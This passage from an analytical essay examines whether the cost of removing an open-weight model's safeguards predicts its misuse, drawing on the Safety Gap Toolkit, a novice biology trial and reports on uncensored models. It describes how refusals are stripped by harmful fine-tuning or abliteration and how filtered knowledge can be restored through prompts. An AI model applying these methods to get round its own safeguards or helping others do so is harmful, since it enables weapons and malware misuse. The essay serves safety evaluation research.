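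However, by the same formula, a large enough increase in cost can work. The formula also assumes that whoever pays for the attack gives away the resulting model, as hobbyists often do after removing a model's refusals. A criminal group that had spent tens of thousands of dollars on data to restore a filtered model's knowledge might keep the model to itself.

### Knowledge multiplied by willingness

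Even a freely available variant is dangerous only if its answers are useful. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, try to measure this by combining what a model knows with how often it agrees to help:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance with dangerous requests.

The safety gap is how much this product rises when somebody removes the safeguards. A language model wrote the dangerous requests, which were questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and an automated judge decided whether each answer complied. The safeguards were removed from Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion weights, either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or, for all but the largest, by abliteration.

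Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it typically raised compliance from under 5% to as much as 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 for all but one of the original models, so a developer who tested only those would have seen almost no difference in danger between the smallest and the largest. With the safeguards removed, the product rose with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

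The gap is a better guide to what a stranger can get from a model than its refusal rate, but it exaggerates what small models can do. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing and always complies scores 0.25. One way to correct for guessing is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%.

This lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest one's from 85% to 80%, so the largest model now scores twice as high as the smallest instead of about one and a half times as high. Even 40% may be too high, since a model can score better on the original questions by using shortcuts such as picking the longest answer.

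A more basic weakness is that accuracy and compliance are measured on different questions. Accuracy comes from the harmless WMDP questions, while compliance comes from dangerous requests, and nobody graded the answers to those requests for accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product of the two numbers will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions. The product also ignores the quality of the model's writing. After fine-tuning, answers to harmless trivia questions were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although abliteration caused little damage.

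A test of what a filtered model remembers can understate the risk, because the model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking provided some protection against this, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

An attacker who has collected the documents needed to retrain a filtered model may therefore not have to retrain it, because they can put the documents in the prompt instead. The recovery budget is then the wrong measure of the protection. Filtering still forces the attacker to find the documents and prevents the model from filling in whatever they leave out. An evaluator can measure how much access to documents matters by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same harmless reference material and comparing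 their scores with and without it.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, a person still has to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do this work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work through tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

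Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could greatly reduce the success rate or more than double it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. By the usual approximation, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

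The results for the separate steps are more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis they designed after seeing the data pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

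The trial is relevant to proxy tasks because Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA and VCT, two of the tests used on gpt-oss. Despite these scores, the models helped participants modestly at most. For the cloning task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise these mistakes. Participants who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

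However, the trial did not include any fine-tuned or open-weight models, and the models it used are now more than a year old. They ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The participants were novices, whereas a trained biologist could spot errors and ask better questions. The participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, as a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

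Hacking tests measure something closer to the actual harm, because an AI agent can carry out the attack itself. Capture-the-flag exercises leave out live defenders and the size of real networks, but using them to predict harm doesn't require knowing whether a novice can follow instructions in a laboratory.

### Misuse on record

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that people use models without safeguards for harmful purposes, though most describe attempts or services rather than completed crimes. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications it found (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking help. They also found applications that produced sexual role-play involving children. Producing such material requires a model that does not refuse, but no scientific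 knowledge, so no test of biology or hacking would predict it.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining open models running on internet-accessible computers. According to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), they found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. They could read the system prompts for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security company Sophos found a subscription service that can generate malware.

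Some of the evidence is hearsay. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, written when the company released v3.2, notes that there were few concrete examples of DeepSeek models causing serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks.

Having few recorded cases of serious harm is weak evidence of safety, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private computer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. If the same people had used an open model, there might have been no record of it.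 Comparing incident counts for open and closed models would therefore make the open ones look safer than they are.

### What else the attacker could use

The Claude case also shows that an attacker doesn't necessarily need an open model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release open weights, cites an argument by Kapoor and colleagues that the risk of an open model must be measured against its substitutes. For fine-tunability, that means comparing capability-per-compute curves. If S*(C) is the best score an attacker can reach with budget C,

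added capability at budget C = S*(C) for the new model − the highest S*(C) among the models already available,

or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose $100 of fine-tuning brings a new model to 70%, while the best existing model reaches 50% at that price but 75% for $10,000. The release then gives a hobbyist 20 points and gives a well-funded group nothing. A comparison at one budget would miss one of these facts.

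OpenAI used a rougher version of this comparison when it decided to release gpt-oss. But when many developers compare their models only with those already available, small increases can add up. If every release is allowed to score three points higher than the last, ten releases can raise the score by 30 points without any developer having to justify more than three. A fixed limit on capability would prevent this, but it would also block releases that add nothing to what attackers already have.

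Substitutes also differ in ways their scores don't measure. A closed model may be more capable, but its developer can refuse requests and ban accounts. An open model a few months behind might be the better choice for someone who needs privacy or thousands of attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open models lag the best closed ones by only several months.

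### Does the cost of an attack deter anyone?

Recovery budgets would help predict misuse if larger budgets deterred people from trying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users probably lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the main concern.

The spread of automated abliteration is some evidence that the effort needed to modify a model affects how many modified models people publish. The number of people or groups producing modified models rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 in the four and a half months after the automated tool appeared. Monthly output nearly quadrupled. Of the producers who used the tool, 48.7% published only one model, compared with 69 to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. The tool may not explain the whole increase, because more open models were also appearing and public interest was probably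 growing, but the growth in output would be hard to explain if effort made no difference.

The tool mainly reduced the skill and time needed, not the computing costs, which were already low. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. A metric that counts only operations would have shown little change when the tool appeared, even though many more people could then do the work. For models that never learned a subject, the equivalent obstacle is finding good data.

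A tool that made modified models easier to produce also didn't obviously increase their use. The number of new GitHub applications built on these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. But growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the tool came out, and 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download and run models. For most would-be users, how easy a model is to run may matter more than how easy it was to modify.

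Developers can also use recovery budgets to compare safeguards, which doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour. They can run the same attacks on two safeguards and pick the one that costs more to undo. If one costs $20 to undo and the other $20,000, the second is better as long as it does no more damage to the model and the testers searched equally hard for a good attack on each. The comparison doesn't show that $20,000 is enough to prevent misuse, and the difference matters little if an equally capable model is available without either safeguard.

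### How to test the prediction

Dombrowski and colleagues measured what models could do without their safeguards but did not follow those models after release. Sokhansanj, 10a Labs, and Lin and colleagues tracked modified models in circulation but did not measure how much fine-tuning each original model needed. A research group could measure models before release, publish forecasts, and check them against what happens over the following year.

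For each model, the group would run the same set of attacks and record separate results for refusals, hazardous knowledge and long-horizon skill. It would also record the model's size, licence, general ability and popularity, because these can affect how often people modify it. A popular model will have more variants than an obscure one even if it is harder to modify. A large model might have few variants simply because hardly anyone can run it. 10a Labs found that 41% of the models in its data had between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, a size that suits home computers.

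After release, the group would record how many days passed before the first public variant appeared, then download the variants and test them. A variant would count as having added capability only if it did better than a version of the original with only its refusals removed. Otherwise, thousands of abliterated models would seem to confirm a forecast of hazardous fine-tuning. The group would also search malicious applications, forum listings and incident reports for the models' names. The people recording these outcomes shouldn't know the forecasts.

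The recovery budget would have to predict outcomes better than popularity, size and general ability alone. By the standard formula, a study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Models from the same family tend to have similar results, so a real study would need more. Serious harm is so rare that a study of this size could probably test only the earlier steps toward it, such as whether people produce and use more capable variants.

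If developers hold back the models with the most alarming results, the study will include only the safer ones, and the correlation will look weaker than it is. If nobody publishes a variant with restored knowledge, the safeguard may have worked, there may have been little demand for that knowledge, or someone may have restored it and kept the variant private. Including similar models without the safeguard would help separate the first two explanations.

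One upcoming release could test whether these measurements predict what happens afterward. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI plans to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. The company removed hacking-related data from the model's training and reports that it scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores. The filtered model outperformed its predecessor, so its release may still give attackers something new.

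Evaluators could measure how much fine-tuning it takes to close the 9.5-point gap and publish a forecast of when a public variant will close it. Moonshot's test is internal, so outsiders would need the company's help or a public test that shows a similar gap. The model also has about 3 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. If no improved variant appears within a year, the evaluators should check whether people have fine-tuned the model for harmless purposes before they attribute this to the filtering.
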